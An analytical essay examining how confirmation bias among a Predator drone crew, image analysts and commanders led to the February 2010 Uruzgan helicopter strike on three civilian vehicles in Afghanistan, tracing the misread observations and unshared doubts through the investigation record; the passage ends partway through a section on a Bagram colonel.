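# Confirmation bias in drone crews' pre-strike observation and the 2010 Uruzgan convoy strike

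## What happened in Uruzgan, and who was watching?

The Uruzgan convoy strike was a US helicopter attack on three vehicles in the mountains of southern Afghanistan on the morning of 21 February 2010. It killed as many as 23 people and wounded 12, all of them civilians. The helicopters fired to protect US and Afghan troops in a village 21 kilometres away. The troops' commander believed that the vehicles held Taliban fighters coming to attack his force. When the helicopters fired, a Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft with a video camera and missiles, had been following the vehicles for more than three and a half hours, and its crew in Nevada shared the commander's belief.

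Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, can lead to such a mistake. A person who expects an attacker can look carefully and honestly, yet still count every ambiguous detail as a sign of attack and dismiss the details that don't fit. Armed forces guard against such errors with a last look, the final human observation of a target before anyone fires, which is meant to catch mistakes and identify civilians. At Uruzgan, people in several places watched for hours without correcting the mistake.

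### The raid and the radio talk

At 02:45 local time, three Chinook helicopters left Firebase Tinsley, a US outpost in north-western Uruzgan province, for the village of Khod, ten minutes' flight away, where the troops were to look for a bomb factory. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory based on the US Army's investigation file, lists those on board as a 12-member Special Forces team, four interpreters, 30 Afghan police officers, 20 Afghan soldiers, and an Air Force sergeant serving as joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), whose job was to communicate with the aircraft. The captain of the Special Forces team commanded the whole operation as ground force commander.

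They then had to wait in the dark, because the Chinooks flew only between dusk and dawn and the commander had no authority to start searching before 06:15. His men spent three hours around a village where they expected trouble because of what had happened on earlier missions. Their firebase was named after a captain who had died six months earlier, after a bomb went off beside his vehicle on a mission to Khod. An ambush on a previous mission had wounded five of the commander's soldiers. The JTAC was on his last mission before going home, and he later told investigators that his anxiety was high.

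The threat to the troops was real. Spotters had warned the Taliban that the helicopters were coming, and almost as soon as the force landed, it overheard insurgents on the radio calling fighters together. In one message, at 04:40, the fighters were told to hide their weapons and wait for morning, when the aircraft would have gone. Five minutes later the commander reported to his headquarters that, judging by the intercepts, two groups of Taliban were moving to surround him, one to the north and one to the south. When the troops later searched Khod, they found 100 sacks of the fertiliser the Taliban used in bombs, along with home-made explosives and 1,000 machine-gun rounds.

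Insurgents were nearby and talking about an attack, but their talk did not reveal where they were. Locating a speaker required separate equipment, and redactions in the file hide whether that equipment contributed anything that night. The link between the voices on the radio and any particular vehicle was an inference from timing and direction, and people at Khod had begun to make that inference before the Predator crew looked at the vehicles. One of the Special Forces soldiers had seen headlights flashing to the north.

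### The vehicles, from first sighting to strike

The headlights belonged to travellers from a cluster of poor villages in Daikundi, the province to the north. Most were Hazaras, a largely Shia people whom the Taliban had persecuted and massacred. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the group included men hoping for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, people with medical appointments, and parents taking children to see relatives. They were heading for the main ring road, and then on to Kandahar, Herat or Kabul. They knew the first stretch ran through Taliban country, so they travelled together and in darkness, according to Holder (2021) in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*. A mechanic in one of the vehicles later said they had been a little afraid of the Taliban but not of government forces.

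At 04:54 an AC-130, a heavily armed aeroplane that had escorted the Chinooks, found the vehicles five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. Its infrared sensors showed trucks full of warm shapes but not whether they were men, women or children, so its commander asked for the Predator, which had a better camera. The Predator pilot reported at 05:09 that he could see one of the vehicles. At 05:34 the AC-130 left because it was short of fuel, leaving the Predator as the only aircraft watching.

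According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander requested helicopters at about 05:40 as a precaution, to have more firepower within reach. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report of "troops in contact", the military phrase for soldiers exchanging fire with the enemy, although nobody at Khod was doing so. Two Kiowas, light armed scout helicopters, took off at about 06:30.

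The travellers, meanwhile, had struggled across a river. At 06:17 they stopped for the dawn prayer, and some of them heard an aircraft they could not see. They drove on slowly over rough tracks, stopping for punctures and an overheated engine, and their route took them west, away from Khod. The Kiowas fired at 08:46 and destroyed all three vehicles. Some people watching the video thought at first that the convoy had hit a Taliban bomb. The first report of women in the wreckage came within six minutes, and the first report of children came within 25 minutes.

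There is no settled count of the dead. Elders from the victims' villages identified 23, and the US Army made 23 compensation payments of $5,000 each to bereaved families. According to Holder, the US military's own investigators counted only 15 or 16. The official announcement, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gave "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, out of more than 30 civilians in the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) puts the number in the vehicles at 30. Accounts also differ on who died. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* gives a US figure of 23 men and an Afghan cabinet figure of 27 people, including four women and a child, while The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports two children among the dead. The figure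 of 23 has the most support, since the villagers knew who had not come home and the Army paid compensation for that number. But the payments do not amount to a count of the bodies, which went to local officials at the scene.

### Who could see, who could speak, who could decide

The Predator's video went to a crew of three at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas. The pilot flew the aircraft and did nearly all the talking on the radio. The sensor operator, in the next seat, pointed the camera. The mission intelligence coordinator sat in a separate room and handled the text messages on a military chat system known as mIRC. The same video went to command posts in Afghanistan and to Hurlburt Field in Florida, where image analysts, known as screeners, typed their assessments into the chat.

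| Who | Where | What they could see | Whom they could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Creech, Nevada | Live video, in its best available quality | JTAC by radio; screeners and command posts by mIRC |
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | The same video, in poorer quality | Predator crew by mIRC |
| JTAC | Khod | No video and no mIRC | Aircraft by radio; ground force commander in person |
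| Ground force commander | Khod | No video and no mIRC | JTAC in person; Kandahar command post by satellite phone |
| Special operations command post | Kandahar | The same video, on a large screen but scratchy | Predator crew by mIRC; ground force commander by satellite phone |
| AC-130 crew, until 05:34 | Over the area | Their own infrared picture | JTAC by radio; Predator crew by radio and unreliable mIRC |
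| Kiowa crews | Over the vehicles at the end | Their own view from the cockpit | JTAC by radio |

The decision to strike belonged to the ground force commander, who would order the JTAC to clear the helicopters to fire. Neither man could see the vehicles. The commander had left behind a portable receiver for drone video because it worked badly on the move, and he reasoned that he had a Predator overhead and analysts with a large screen. The Predator crew did not know he had no video. He therefore knew about the convoy mostly from what the pilot chose to say over the radio and the JTAC passed on, and from intercepted Taliban communications.

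When the screeners saw something that mattered, they reported it by chat to the Predator crew, and the pilot decided how to put it to the JTAC. Officers at the Kandahar command post could have bypassed the crew, because they had access to the same chat and a satellite phone link to the commander. But according to Geographical Imaginations, the captain on watch there was three weeks into the job and had eight to ten operations to monitor on a normal shift. The three more senior officers still at the post were asleep. The captain made no entry in the mission log for two hours after 05:36.

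The watchers also had a poor picture. The screeners complained about the video's quality, and for most of the night it was infrared, which shows heat in black and white. The camera's view was narrow, and the sensor operator chose to follow the pickup truck in front, so while the convoy was moving the screen usually showed only that truck and part of the next one. The people in the open back of the pickup were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, where the watchers could see passengers only when they got out.

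A strike meant to kill a particular Taliban leader would have needed a more senior officer's approval, but for a strike in self-defence the commander's own judgement was enough. Military lawyers were available at Kandahar and at the higher headquarters in Bagram, but the officers on watch did not call any of them.

### The rules the commander had to satisfy

Nobody in the vehicles had fired a shot, so the case for attacking them rested on what the US rules of engagement call hostile intent: the threat of imminent use of force against US forces or others under their protection. Hostile intent allows soldiers to shoot first. Holder traces the working definition of "imminent" to a change in 2005, under which the word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Under that definition, a convoy hours away over bad tracks could arguably count as an imminent threat.

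The commander also needed positive identification (PID), which means reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. That requires judging both who someone is and what they are doing. When the crews discussed PID that night, they often reduced it to whether anyone could see a weapon. The difference matters because rifles are common in Afghanistan among men who are not insurgents.

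The Tactical Directive of July 2009 applied to both. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued it two months after air strikes at Granai, in the west of the country, had killed at least 26 civilians and perhaps as many as 147. In it, he told commanders at every level to scrutinise and limit air attacks on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He made an exception for self-defence when there was no other option, and the commander at Khod understood his own decision as self-defence. The Army's investigator later found no breach of the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against the directive's intention.

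### Why so much is known

McChrystal ordered an inquiry within hours of learning about the civilian casualties, and gave it to Major General Timothy McHale. His team worked under Army Regulation 15-6, which governs fact-finding investigations. They took sworn statements from soldiers, aircrew, screeners and lawyers, and interviewed survivors. The file runs to more than 2,000 pages. The Pentagon at first refused to release it, but did in May 2011 after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court. According to Holder, it contains 57 interviews and a 76-page transcript of what the Predator crew said to one another and over the radio.

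Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) had already published a version of that transcript in the Los Angeles Times in April 2011, as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. They said it came from the Air Force through a Freedom of Information request, but the Air Force later told Gregory that it had not released that version. The transcript is the most valuable document in the case because it records what the crew said while they still thought they were watching the Taliban. The interviews all date from after the strike, when every witness knew who had been in the vehicles and several had careers to protect. Holder, writing in 2021, knew of no other public record of a military drone crew at work during a live operation.

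The public record lacks important evidence. The military has not released the video, apart from two still frames of a missile hitting the lead vehicle, so outsiders cannot compare what the crew said with what was on the screen. The chat log is also missing, so the screeners' messages are known only where the crew read them aloud or an investigator asked about them later. At least 400 pages remain secret. The file contains an interview with the Predator's pilot but none with the mission intelligence coordinator, who read out the screeners' messages, or with either of the two sensor operators who worked the camera that morning.

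## How did the crew interpret the people and what they carried?

The JTAC had decided what the vehicles were before the Predator's camera reached them. At 04:54 the AC-130's crew told him that they were tracking three vehicles. A minute later he replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that he would have to work on getting "enough to engage". He was relying on intercepted radio talk, from which he had gathered that a Taliban quick reaction force was coming. Holder interprets the exchange as showing that the JTAC treated the vehicles as hostile from that moment and then had only to justify a strike on them.

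The soldiers at Khod had other reasons to suspect the vehicles. Their Afghan partners told them that nobody drove down from the north at night with headlights on, and that the vehicles must be bringing reinforcements, because they had seen that sort of thing before. The JTAC thought anyone with a vehicle in such a poor district was probably Taliban or had Taliban backing. Such local knowledge deserves some weight, but fighters hoping to surprise an American force would have good reason to turn their headlights off, and nobody seems to have treated the lights as evidence that the travellers were not fighters.

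At 05:03 the JTAC said he was "pretty sure we are covered". He thought the vehicles' "tactical manoeuvring" and the intercepts together showed hostile intent. He first planned to have the AC-130 fire ahead of the vehicles to block their way. The AC-130's crew asked whether the Predator could take a look first. He agreed at 05:07 and asked for the drone's crew to see if they could positively identify any weapons. A minute later he added that "we would really like to take out those trucks".

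The crew's job was to find weapons, and someone looking for a rifle will take not seeing one to mean only that they haven't found it yet. Nobody asked the crew to find out who was in the vehicles. Someone trying to learn that would want to know about women, children and luggage, because each would help show who the passengers were.

### Guesses that came back as sightings

The Predator pilot had been listening to this conversation on the radio. His crew began tracking the first vehicle at about 05:10, and at 05:12 he reported "definite tactical movement", with no weapons identified. Holder wonders how he could have worked that out in a couple of minutes. The pilot later told McHale's team that the talk of tactical manoeuvre had started with the AC-130, so he probably picked up the idea from the radio and repeated it to the JTAC, who had no way of knowing that it wasn't an independent judgement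 made with a better camera.

Something similar happened with the supposed Taliban commander. In a long selection from the transcript published by Swanson, an anti-war writer, the JTAC said at 05:24 that there might be a high-level Taliban leader present. The crew looked at their screens and decided that one of the figures could well be an important man watching from a distance, with a security detail around him. At 05:25 the pilot radioed the JTAC's guess back to him as an observation, saying there could be "a commander over watching".

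Descriptions of what people were carrying also became more specific. At about 05:13 the pilot reported people carrying things he could not identify. A minute later the JTAC mentioned "cylindrical objects" and said that the ground force commander intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. Swanson's selection omits some lines between these messages, so the word "cylindrical" may have come from one of those.

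The table below lists the main sightings from then on. The passengers had no weapons, but nobody has established what most of the objects were. The innocent explanations in the table are therefore everyday possibilities, except that there were children in the convoy and passengers did pray.

| What was visible | An innocent reading | The crew's reading | What the pilot told the JTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
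| 05:29: cold patches on the men's chests | Thick clothing, blankets or bundles | Rifles under their clothes | Soon afterwards, that one man was carrying something unidentified |
| 05:34: a man climbing into the pickup with something on his shoulder | A bag or a tool | A rifle | The screeners had called a "possible rifle" |
| 05:36 to 05:40: small figures by an SUV | Children travelling with their families | Probably a mistake, or a teenager | "Two possible children" |
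| About 05:41: a scuffle in the back of the pickup | Passengers squeezing into a full truck | Fighters forcing someone aboard | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 06:17: about 20 people praying | The ordinary dawn prayer | Taliban preparing to attack | About 20 people were praying, three and a half miles from the troops |
| 06:24: a man by an SUV holding an object | Almost anything long and thin | A rifle | The screeners had called an apparent weapon |
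| About 07:30: people outside the vehicles, most without visible rifles | They had none | They had left the rifles inside | No mortar seen "yet" |
| 07:38: one or two small figures in the group | Children | Boys of about 12 | "Two possible children", then "potential adolescents", then one adolescent |

### Rifles under the clothes

The crew initially showed some caution about identifying weapons. At about 05:15 the pilot asked whether an object was a rifle. The sensor operator thought it might be a warm patch where a man had been sitting, and the pilot let it go, saying he had been hoping they could make one out. The sensor operator added that he had only been able to recognise a rifle when someone moved it around, slung it over a shoulder or fired it.

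At 05:29, he remarked that the men all had a cold spot on their chests. An infrared camera shows anything cooler than its surroundings, so a coat or a blanket could look like this on a February night in the mountains. The pilot instead explained the spots by saying that men in the area had lately been wrapping things up in their "man dresses" (the long shirts that most Afghan men wear) "so you can't PID it".

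According to Geographical Imaginations, the sensor operator backed him up by recalling a strike a couple of weeks earlier, in which a crew had watched some men for hours without seeing a rifle, and pictures of the bodies had then shown all sorts of gear. That was a fair reason not to assume that men without visible rifles were unarmed, but it wasn't evidence that these men were hiding rifles. Once the crew took a visible rifle as a sign of a fighter, and the lack of one as a sign that a fighter was hiding his, no result of the search could count in the passengers' favour.

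Within minutes, the crew noticed a man by the pickup with something that he seemed to sling over his shoulder or shift between his arms as he climbed in. The sensor operator thought it was a rifle, and the pilot agreed. The screeners then sent a message calling it a possible weapon, and at 05:34 the pilot broadcast a "possible rifle". The JTAC answered that they had to be careful with the rules of engagement, and the sensor operator concluded that it "sounds like they need more than possible".

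Reports became less cautious further up the chain of command. The log at the Kandahar command post records that at 05:36 the ground force commander reported that the drone had positively identified between 43 and 55 people, in two groups, carrying weapons. The Predator crew had reported one possible rifle and some objects they couldn't make out. About an hour later, one of the Kiowa crews, just after take-off, described the enemy as two or three "technical trucks", meaning pickups with mounted guns, "with heavy weapons". The drone crew never saw a heavy weapon. Gregory could find only one earlier report that mentioned any, from 03:30, before anyone had spotted the vehicles, and it concerned fighters coming from the opposite direction.

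The crew's vocabulary also changed at 05:34. Until then they had spoken of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". The screeners used the term "MAM" (military-aged male) in their message about the possible weapon, and the crew routinely used it from then on. Holder places the term's first use later, at the prayer stop, but two details in his account fit 05:34. The phrase he quotes comes from the weapon call, and he says that the first report of children came shortly after the term's first use.

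The rules of engagement do not contain the phrase "military-aged male". Holder describes it as a working shortcut, under which US forces tended to presume that men were combatants and that women, children and old people were not. A camera at 14,000 feet can sometimes show whether a figure is a grown man but can hardly ever show whether he is a fighter, so observers used the first to judge the second. The JTAC told investigators that the category could include a boy of 13. McHale later recommended dropping the phrase.

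### "At least one child"

At 05:36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the SUVs, and at 05:37 they said the child was helping the men load it. The sensor operator swore, asked where the child was, and wanted a still picture. "I don't think they have kids out at this hour," he said. The pilot focused on the loading and said that if the child was assisting a military-aged male, "that means he's guilty". The sensor operator conceded that it might be a teenager, but said he had seen nobody that short.

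The pilot then asked why the screener hadn't said "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to call children and so slow to call a rifle. The complaint was wrong, since the screeners had called a possible rifle about three minutes earlier. They looked again, as the crew had demanded, and their next message raised the number of children from one to two. The mission intelligence coordinator read it aloud and added that he hadn't seen two children.

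At 05:38, the pilot told the JTAC by radio that the screeners were calling a possible rifle in the pickup and "two possible children" in the SUV. The screeners had described the weapon as possible, but the pilot seems to have added the word to their report of children, which made the two calls sound equally uncertain. At McHale's invitation, an intelligence sergeant at Bagram read the chat messages into the record from a printout, and none of the messages about children had a qualifier. The sergeant later maintained that everything was only "possible" before the strike.

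In his defence, the pilot told McHale that when the screeners called something and his crew were unsure of it, they would pass it on as a possible. That habit is honest enough, since he hadn't seen the children and was responsible for what he said on the radio. But he presented his own doubt as the screeners' assessment. If he had said that the screeners reported two children and that his crew couldn't see them, the JTAC would have known that they disagreed. Instead, the JTAC acknowledged the message and repeated the commander's plan to let the vehicles come closer, wait for helicopters and "take out the whole lot of them".

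The sensor operator kept grumbling that he doubted the call. At 05:40 the screeners sent another message saying that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The mission intelligence coordinator asked whether that was the child getting in now. A closer look at the SUV could have settled the argument, but the vehicles were starting to move, and the sensor operator said he would stay with the pickup, where the suspected rifle was. That was a reason to follow it, but it meant he was looking for the evidence the crew hoped to find instead of the evidence of a child that they had just demanded.

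### Human shields

At about 05:41 the crew saw some kind of scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot said somebody had been thrown in, and the sensor operator had seen two men wrestling. The pilot concluded that the group was probably holding civilians close to deter an attack, and he radioed the JTAC about "potential use of human shields" without first asking the screeners what they had seen.

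Gregory leaves open whether the crew were reinterpreting the screeners' last message, which described a man assisting a child. If so, they interpreted help as force and placed it in the pickup instead of the SUV. Otherwise, they inferred a hostage situation from a few seconds of jostling in an overcrowded truck.

A report of human shields should in principle protect people, because it means civilians are present. The commander of an Air Force reconnaissance squadron later told McHale that it would make everyone more cautious about shooting. But calling civilians human shields also presupposes that the people holding them are the enemy, and in this case it changed what the crew were willing to believe. At 05:37 they had scoffed at the idea of children. At 05:51, when the conversation turned to the rules of engagement, the pilot mentioned the "potential children and potential shields" he had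 reported and said that both were "pretty accurate now". He had no better view of any child than before, but he could believe that children were there as hostages, though not as passengers.

Other people watching explained the small figures differently. At 05:46 the mission intelligence coordinator read aloud from the chat that the Kandahar command post was calling them midgets.

### The dawn prayer

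After a third vehicle joined the first two, at about 06:02, the mission intelligence coordinator described it as guilty by association. At 06:17 all three stopped and the passengers got out to pray. The pilot accurately told the JTAC that about 20 people were praying outside the trucks. Inside the control station the sensor operator said, "I mean seriously, that's what they do." (Holder attributes the line to the pilot, but Swanson and Gregory both attribute it to the sensor operator.) The mission intelligence coordinator agreed that the passengers were going to do "something nefarious".

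An observation supports one explanation over another only if it's more likely under the first. Observant Muslims pray at dawn, so a Taliban unit and a party of shopkeepers and students would both stop for the prayer. Seeing people pray therefore couldn't help anyone tell the two groups apart.

The link between prayer and attack came from training. The primary screener told investigators that she found the prayer very suspicious because "we are taught that they do this before an attack". An officer at Kandahar thought it might be a last prayer before fighting. The training may have been right that fighters pray before they attack, but it didn't account for everyone who prays every morning without attacking anyone.

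The stop also gave the best chance so far to see who was there. One of the women later recalled that both men and women had got out. At about 06:16 the sensor operator froze the picture for roughly ten seconds so that others could take a still, apparently in response to a request during the argument over the children. Gregory found no sign that McHale's team ever looked into what happened to the still.

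A couple of minutes later, the crew noticed a spot on the infrared image, in the back of one of the trucks. The sensor operator said, "It's all their guns." When the screeners reported an adolescent near the SUV, he replied that teenagers can fight.

### A lower bar for weapons

At 06:24 the screeners reported a weapon in the hands of a man near an SUV. About two minutes later the mission intelligence coordinator read out another report of a weapon, this one on the ground, that somebody might have picked up. The sensor operator answered, "I didn't quite catch that but I believe it."

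He hadn't seen the children at 05:37 either. He had sworn then, asked where they were and wanted a picture. Both reports came through the same colleague from the same analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video. He disputed the report of children for several minutes but accepted the other on trust.

The crew's doubts about the reports of children were partly defensible. Anyone with good grounds for thinking he is watching fighters should find a child more surprising than a rifle, and it is sensible to ask for a second look at a surprising report. The crew also had to consider the soldiers on the ground, who might die if the crew missed a weapon. But the screeners looked again and reported more children, and the crew remained just as doubtful. The reports of weapons needed at least as much checking, because the whole case for a strike depended on them and the sensor operator himself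 had said that rifles were hard to recognise on his screen. A mistaken report of a rifle might lead to the death of a family, whereas a mistaken report of a child might make the commander wait longer than he needed to.

Holder treats the weapons reported at the prayer stop as the first confirmed ones, and counts three rifles identified during the whole watch. By 07:24, the mission intelligence coordinator took it as settled that the group was armed. "At least we know these guys have weapons," he said. After the strike, the crew searched the video for weapons and found none.

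### The repair stop

A minute or so later the vehicles stopped for repairs for about 45 minutes, and people got out and stood around. The sensor operator thought he saw one man put a weapon down by the truck, and the pilot wanted to see whether the screeners would report it. Otherwise, no rifles were visible. At about 07:31 the sensor operator explained this by saying that the people had probably left most of their weapons in the vehicles. In the same remark he mentioned seeing "a short dude".

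The JTAC told the crew that he wanted more than AK-47 rifles and was looking for something large and obvious, such as a mortar. The pilot said that they hadn't seen one yet and promised to keep watching. A few minutes later the crew discussed whether a dismantled mortar might be in the back of an SUV, with the passengers perhaps sitting on the tubes. They had been watching for more than two hours without seeing such weapons, and were now speculating about ones hidden from view.

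The pilot did raise the right explanation at 07:35. In Swanson's selection, he said that if this wasn't an enemy force, the only other thing he could see was "the locals trying to get away", then added, "But I don't think so." Holder therefore overstates the case when he claims that no one in the transcript ever suggests the passengers might not be Taliban. The pilot thought of an innocent explanation unprompted, more than an hour before the strike, but he didn't follow it up, either by passing it to the JTAC or by asking the screeners what they would expect to see if it were true.

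The question of children came up again at about 07:37, when the sensor operator, who had doubted for two hours that there were any, said he had seen one person who looked short enough to be a child. At 07:38 the pilot gave the JTAC the screeners' count: 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The JTAC asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without checking with the screeners, the sensor operator suggested an age of about 12, closer to adolescents or teens, and the pilot radioed "potential adolescents" in their early teens. The screeners then agreed to "adolescents" and, by about 07:40, had cut the number to one. The JTAC said he would tell the ground force commander, but that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

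He told McHale that he had worked alongside teenage Afghan soldiers and police and had seen them be cold-blooded in battle. The ground force commander said the Afghan forces included fighters as young as 12. Holder notes that the United Nations has reported on the Taliban's use of child soldiers, and that under the law of war a child who takes a direct part in the fighting can lose the protection given to civilians.

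All of that depends on the child having a weapon or otherwise joining in, and nobody had reported a child with a weapon. The screeners had seen a child helping to load a car. At 08:39, seven minutes before the Kiowas fired, the pilot left out this condition when he told someone in the control station about his exchange with the JTAC. He said the boy was probably in the "double digits age range" and that the JTAC had said "that's old enough to be dangerous".

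Over three hours, "child" became "possible children", then "potential adolescents", then one adolescent, and finally someone old enough to be dangerous. Each change could pass for a small clarification. Only the screeners' reduction of the count from two to one could have come from another look at the video. The other changes came from people discussing ages they had no way to measure. A military lawyer at Kandahar who watched the same feed soon after 08:00 reasoned in the opposite direction. He told McHale the picture was so poor that anyone who looked like a child on it must be fairly young.

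### What the screeners got wrong

The screeners identified the children correctly and early, but they also made mistakes. They reported a possible weapon at 05:34 and more weapons at the prayer stop, though there were none. They shared the crew's suspicion of the prayer. After the sensor operator proposed the word "adolescents", they accepted it and then dropped one of the two children from their reports.

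The screeners' worst mistake was the count at 07:38, when they reported 23 people and no women. At least 30 people were travelling, including women. Some passengers may have stayed inside the vehicles, and the picture had been poor for most of the night. That explains why the screeners missed the women, but they should have reported that they hadn't identified any, rather than "no females", which meant that none were there. According to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, the Army also found that nobody saw women in the vehicles, and it faulted the drone crew for inaccurately reporting the two children.

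The screeners' weapon calls did further damage because they looked like independent confirmation. After one such call, the pilot said he would make his radio call, then look at the chat and find that the screeners "will have said the same thing". But the screeners, who were in Florida, were watching the same video in worse quality and had learned to find the same things suspicious. When both the crew and the screeners thought a blur was a rifle, the JTAC had little more evidence than if only one of them had.

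The pilot held to the earlier identification of the group as male even after the strike. At 08:53, with the vehicles burning, a safety observer who had joined the crew asked whether the people on the screen were wearing burqas. The sensor operator said that was what it looked like. The pilot objected that "they were all PIDed as males" and that there were no females in the group. The sensor operator then described a figure wearing jewellery "like a girl", and decided that if it was a girl, she was a big one. By contrast, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Kiowa crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes and recognised that there were women and children below. A woman and three children were among the wounded.

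## Why did the doubts raised before the strike not stop it?

By 07:00 the three vehicles were driving west along a ridge, away from Khod. This was the strongest evidence that they were not on their way to attack the troops there, and their direction was much easier to make out on the Predator's video than the difference between a child and a short man. Image analysts in Florida told the Predator crew about it, officers at Kandahar discussed it, and a military lawyer advised against an air strike, but none of this reached the ground force commander.

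### Any direction but north

The commander had asked for helicopters, and Kandahar had told him that A-10s, attack aircraft built to support ground troops, might come as well. Instead, shortly before 06:55, two F-15E fast jets flew over the area. According to Geographical Imaginations, the commander called Kandahar, furious because he thought the noise had alerted the people in the vehicles. The JTAC told the Predator pilot that when the jets appeared, everyone on the Taliban's radios had started talking about stopping movement. The vehicles seemed to turn west at the same time.

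The vehicles had probably turned west before the jets arrived. In an exchange from 06:40 that Holder reproduces, the sensor operator said the vehicles were heading "kinda west" because that was how the road went, and the pilot told the JTAC that they were following a ridgeline to the west. The jets hadn't arrived by then, so they can't have caused the turn, but they gave everyone a reason to think that an enemy force had been frightened and changed its plan.

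At 07:08 the JTAC told the pilot that the vehicles were either trying to flank his force (circle round to attack from another side) or continuing west to avoid a fight. The pilot said he couldn't tell yet whether they were flanking or getting out of the area. Holder points out that both explanations assumed the people in the vehicles were fighters. The sensor operator then argued against the second explanation, saying he thought that if they were trying to get out, "they'd go back home".

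McHale's team later asked the JTAC whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack. "Travelled north," he replied. The watchers thought the convoy was coming to attack when it drove south towards Khod, and that it might be circling round to attack from another direction when it drove west. The passengers had come from the north, so they would have had to abandon their journey to look innocent, and they had no way of knowing this.

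A flanking force may well drive away from its target first so that it can attack from an unexpected side, but at some point it has to turn back. Holder's map appears to show at least three roads to Khod that the vehicles could have taken but didn't. Each road they passed should have made flanking less likely, yet the crew just started watching for the next one. The sensor operator pointed out a valley that seemed to lead straight to the village, and at 07:16 the pilot told the JTAC that the valley would show whether the vehicles were turning south. At 07:28 one of the crew mentioned another road, about a mile ahead, that would take them east. By 08:06 the JTAC was asking to hear "as soon as they turn eastbound", and the pilot promised to tell him. Nobody had decided how far the vehicles would have to go before the crew concluded that they weren't coming back.

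The word "flanking" also mattered legally. A convoy leaving the area could hardly be about to attack anyone, but one that was flanking could still count as an imminent threat under the loose American definition of "imminent". Holder argues that this allowed the convoy to be treated as a threat more or less indefinitely, however far it drove. In its 2012 guidance on preventing civilian casualties, the Army warned that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent.

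### The screeners' two messages

At Hurlburt Field, the primary screener was watching the video while a colleague tracked the vehicles on a digital map. At 07:10 she and another analyst agreed that the vehicles were moving west, out of the area. She sent the Predator crew a chat message saying it "looks like they are evading the area". The mission intelligence coordinator answered that the vehicles might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She still disagreed, because the vehicles had passed every road they could have used to flank the troops, and wrote back that they were "too far away from blue forces [friendly troops] to be flanking". He replied that the F-15s had spooked the convoy earlier.

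If the jets had scared the vehicles off, then the vehicles were leaving, as she had said, so his reply didn't answer her point. According to Geographical Imaginations, at 07:19 he also suggested to the rest of the crew that the group might have been spooked and "called it off", but he didn't mention that the screeners also thought the vehicles were leaving. The pilot asked whether they were turning south. The coordinator immediately agreed, and the pilot told the JTAC that the road was trending to the south. At 07:22 the pilot admitted to his crew that he really didn't know where the vehicles were going.

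Neither of the screener's messages reached the JTAC, and she didn't know the crew had kept her assessment to themselves. The pilot told McHale's team that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call", because it kept the troops safe. One of his questioners, a former brigade commander, had always taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

An Air Force review later defended the pilot on the grounds that he had reported the vehicles' position and direction, and that interpreting this information was the ground force commander's job. That is partly fair, since the JTAC knew the vehicles had gone west and had suggested that they might be avoiding a fight. But he didn't know that trained analysts had checked the roads on a map and rejected the idea that the vehicles were flanking. The pilot could have told him this and still warned him to watch for a turn towards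 Khod.

The screener's messages disputed what the vehicles were doing, but not whose they were. The crew could accept that the vehicles were evading and still think they were full of Taliban, since an enemy might also evade. In *Angry Eyes (2)*, an earlier essay on the strike, Gregory quotes a screener who told investigators, "I don't know how they determined these vehicles to be hostile," but neither message at 07:10 raised that question.

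### The lawyer's advice

The shift changed at Kandahar at 07:35. The new battle captain, the officer in charge of the watch, found the night staff fixated on the Predator video. He needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. He accepted that the people in the vehicles were probably hostile, but he could see that they were moving away from Khod, and he had never seen anyone call for an air strike in such a situation. He got out his copy of the Tactical Directive, then sent for the command post's lawyer.

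Captain Brad Cowan arrived shortly after 08:00. According to Geographical Imaginations, he had been in Afghanistan only since January, and on his previous tour in Iraq he had mainly represented soldiers at courts martial and in investigations. He asked for the straight-line distance between the convoy and the troops, and a staff member measured it on a map as 12.8 kilometres. He also read the reports and watched the video.

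He advised that there weren't sufficient grounds for an air strike. The vehicles were moving away, and he had seen nothing on the video to indicate a hostile act or hostile intent. The reports of children made him hesitate. He wanted evidence of weapons heavier than AK-47s, because "everybody has a weapon in this country". He had heard the theory that the Taliban pray before battle, but it didn't change his mind. He recommended a show of force, or some other step short of an attack.

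Cowan, the lawyer, had no better information than anyone else at Kandahar. But the battle captain had asked him whether the evidence justified force, so he compared it with the rules and checked the distance. He was less clear when McHale's team questioned him afterwards. He said that he took imminent to mean immediate and hadn't thought the threat was immediate. But he also said that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". He had advised against a strike and recommended an alternative, but he had not declared a strike illegal.

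### Colonel Benton's mistake

At 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton telephoned Kandahar from Bagram, where he commanded the special operations headquarters one level above Kandahar's. His staff had woken him earlier, and he recalled being told that troops were in contact with the enemy. When he walked into his command post, he asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy said that the commander at Khod was letting the vehicles come close enough to see, and that this was the right approach. Benton swore at him and left the room.

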